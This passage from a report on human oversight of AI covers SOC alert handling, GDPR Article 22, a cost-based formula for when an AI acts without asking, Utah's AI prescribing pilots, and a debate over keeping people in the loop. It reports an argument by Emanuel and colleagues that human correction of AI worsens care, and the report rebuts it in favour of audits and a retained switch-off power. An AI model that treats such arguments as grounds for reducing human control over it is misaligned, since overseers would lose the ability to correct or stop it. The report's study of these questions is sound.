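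The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation.

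Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. So Article 22 doesn't require a human to review every case, and the review it guarantees can come after the decision.

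An organization can't avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. Green quotes regulators' guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst who approves an alert every 64 seconds might not meet that standard.

For defenders, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the decision affects a person. Quarantining a supplier's email will seldom affect anyone significantly, but freezing a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud or locking an employee out of work for a week could. Under Recital 71, EU or national law may authorize fully automated decisions for purposes that include preventing fraud and keeping a service secure.

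### Allocation by consequence

The law's distinction between serious and minor effects also helps decide what an AI may do alone. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for SOC work, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level depends on how complex the task is, how critical the affected business operations are, and how risky the action is, and a confidence threshold alone does not account for most of these factors.

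Suppose a hospital's AI is 98 percent sure that an email is malicious and equally sure that malware has infected a server holding patient records. It can quarantine the email and shut down the server, or ask a person first. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the AI's confidence is calibrated and that the person always decides correctly.

1. Quarantining a harmless email costs $50 in delay, because the recipient can ask for its release. Leaving a malicious email in place until an analyst is free costs $200 on average, and the analyst's time costs $10.
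2. Acting alone on the email has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50, or $1. Asking first costs 0.98 × $200 + $10, or $206. The AI should quarantine it.
3. Wrongly shutting down the server costs $2 million, because staff lose access to records, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Waiting ten minutes for the engineer on call lets a real infection do another $20,000 of damage, and the call costs $100.
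4. Acting alone on the server has an expected cost of 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000. Asking first costs 0.98 × $20,000 + $100, or $19,700. The AI should ask.

If F is the cost of a wrongful action, D the damage that a real threat does during the wait and r the cost of the review, the AI should act alone when its confidence is above

(F − r) / (F + D)

This comes to 16 percent for the email and 99 percent for the server. A system that acted on everything above 95 percent would leave an email it was 90 percent sure about in the inbox, and it would shut down the server.

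By the same calculation, the AI should shut the server down immediately, without asking, if the malware is spreading fast enough to do more than about $41,000 of damage in ten minutes. Attackers know that delay helps them and can strike at night, when the engineer is slow to answer. While it waits for an answer, the hospital could let the AI take a smaller step, such as cutting the server's connection to the internet while leaving it available to the wards. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers.

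Letting the AI shut down the server whenever its confidence passed 99 percent would be risky. A hospital has far too few past shutdowns to tell whether an AI that reports 99.5 percent confidence is right only 98 percent of the time, which would make one shutdown in 50 a mistake. For rare actions with severe consequences, a rule that the AI must always ask first is safer. Even if the AI is right about the infection, the engineer may know, for example, that surgeons are in the middle of an operation or that a backup can take over.

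Closing a case is also an action and needs the same treatment. The AI was 95 percent sure that Dana's email was harmless, but if it was wrong, a large payment could go to a criminal. A rule based on consequences would send every email about new bank details to a person, however confident the AI was.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put both consequence limits and gradually lighter review into practice, in medicine. In the fall of 2026, the state let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the approval for Becker's Hospital Review, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of physician review:

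| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approve each prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | 500 | Review prescriptions every day, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review a sample every week |

In this report's terms, the physicians start as reviewers and end as auditors. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

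Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. That figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed, or how serious those disagreements were. ASCO AI in Oncology defines the stages by number of patients and mentions no error rate that would return the AI to an earlier stage.

A SOC could copy the stages, but it should count threats instead of cases. At 1,000 reports a month, the first 100 reports would take about three days and include only ten threats. An AI with 90 percent recall would miss one of them on average and an AI with 70 percent recall would miss three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waiting for 100 threats would take a month and give a much better estimate of recall. The SOC would also need a rule for moving back a stage if attackers adapt.

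A second pilot more clearly divides work by consequence rather than by the AI's confidence. The Utah Department of Commerce lets an AI from the company Legion renew existing prescriptions but not start new ones, change doses or prescribe controlled substances or antipsychotics. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

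Another program, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Utah's medical licensing board challenged the program, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. The state's AI office found that the program was operating safely and declined to suspend it. The office may well have been right, but the people with the medical expertise were not the ones with the power to stop the AI. The same is true in a SOC if its auditors find the errors but a manager with other priorities decides whether to act.

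Responsibility is unsettled too. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI takes on the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could pay for harm but doesn't settle which person should have prevented it.

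### Should people keep the decision if the AI is better?

The case against keeping people involved is strongest where mistakes can kill. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, on five tasks that include diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. They also think that people who stay involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its results worse, which would harm patients.

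epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. On real patient cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it had 76 percent. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system chose appropriate treatment 90 percent of the time and primary care physicians 37 percent. They also rely on the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues.

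Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as the chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI. The loss from involving a doctor also varies, and was only about two points in the trial by Everett and colleagues when doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The models in these studies are old, though, and newer ones would probably strengthen the argument.

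The argument also doesn't apply to many kinds of oversight. An auditor who examines a decision after it takes effect can't make it worse, and neither can a manager who sets a threshold based on audit results. Emanuel and colleagues give good reasons to drop routine approval of each answer, but not to drop random audits or give up the power to switch the AI off.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which treatment is safer.

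Accountability is a better argument for having people judge individual cases. Someone harmed by a decision can reasonably demand an explanation, a chance to object and a person who answers for it. A person who judged the case can provide all three, while one who only set a threshold can explain the policy but not why it was right in this case. People accept slower and less consistent decisions from courts partly for this reason, so they might also accept somewhat less accurate decisions from people overseeing an AI.

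In the phishing scenario with 500 reports, however, full review caught one more threat than the agent alone and raised 44 more false alarms. That many extra false alarms are hard to justify just to have a person approve every decision, since most of the emails affect nobody. Human review would be easier to justify in the few cases where the SOC accuses an employee of stealing data, because the employee has a claim to a hearing.

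The other argument concerns independent judgment. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, starts from the view that people should replace their own reasoning with the verdict of a more reliable AI, since any compromise between the two risks lowering accuracy. He rejects this because people who stop reasoning can't notice when the AI goes wrong, and they lose their expertise. He would have people treat the AI's answer as strong evidence alongside their own. They would normally defer to it, but withhold deference on four grounds:

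- The case lies outside the area where someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Each ground for overriding the AI has an equivalent in a SOC. A new kind of attack falls outside the area where the AI was validated, audits can reveal recurring errors, a second AI with a different design can give a different answer, and an analyst can get new evidence by calling purchasing. Because the default is to defer to the AI, Lange's rule supports selective overrides much better than routine second-guessing.

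It only works if people can tell when one of the grounds applies. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, analysts could count the same evidence twice, thinking they had noticed something new when the AI had already considered it. A list of the records the AI examined would make this easier to check.

The people affected by the decisions may have their own idea of control. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, asked 40 Australian women of screening age about four ways to use AI. The women watched videos on how AI and screening work, then discussed the options in eight groups.

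The women rejected AI working alone, and some said they would never accept it. They disagreed about the other three options, which were AI advice to two radiologists, AI in place of one radiologist, and triage in which AI alone reads the low-risk images. Supporters of triage thought people could keep control by setting a cautious threshold and concentrating on the riskiest images. Opponents thought control meant a human decision on every mammogram, and evidence that triage was safe didn't persuade them. Some women suggested auditing closed cases by having people check a subset of the images that AI had read alone.

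A sample of forty volunteers can't show how common these views are, and the discussions took place in 2022, before the MASAI results. Popic and colleagues still expect that, even with better accuracy, some women won't accept final decisions by AI if clinicians are available to make them. Employees probably care less about who sorts their reported emails than about who reads their mammograms. They may care more if an AI can lock their accounts, and an organization could ask them before giving the AI that power.
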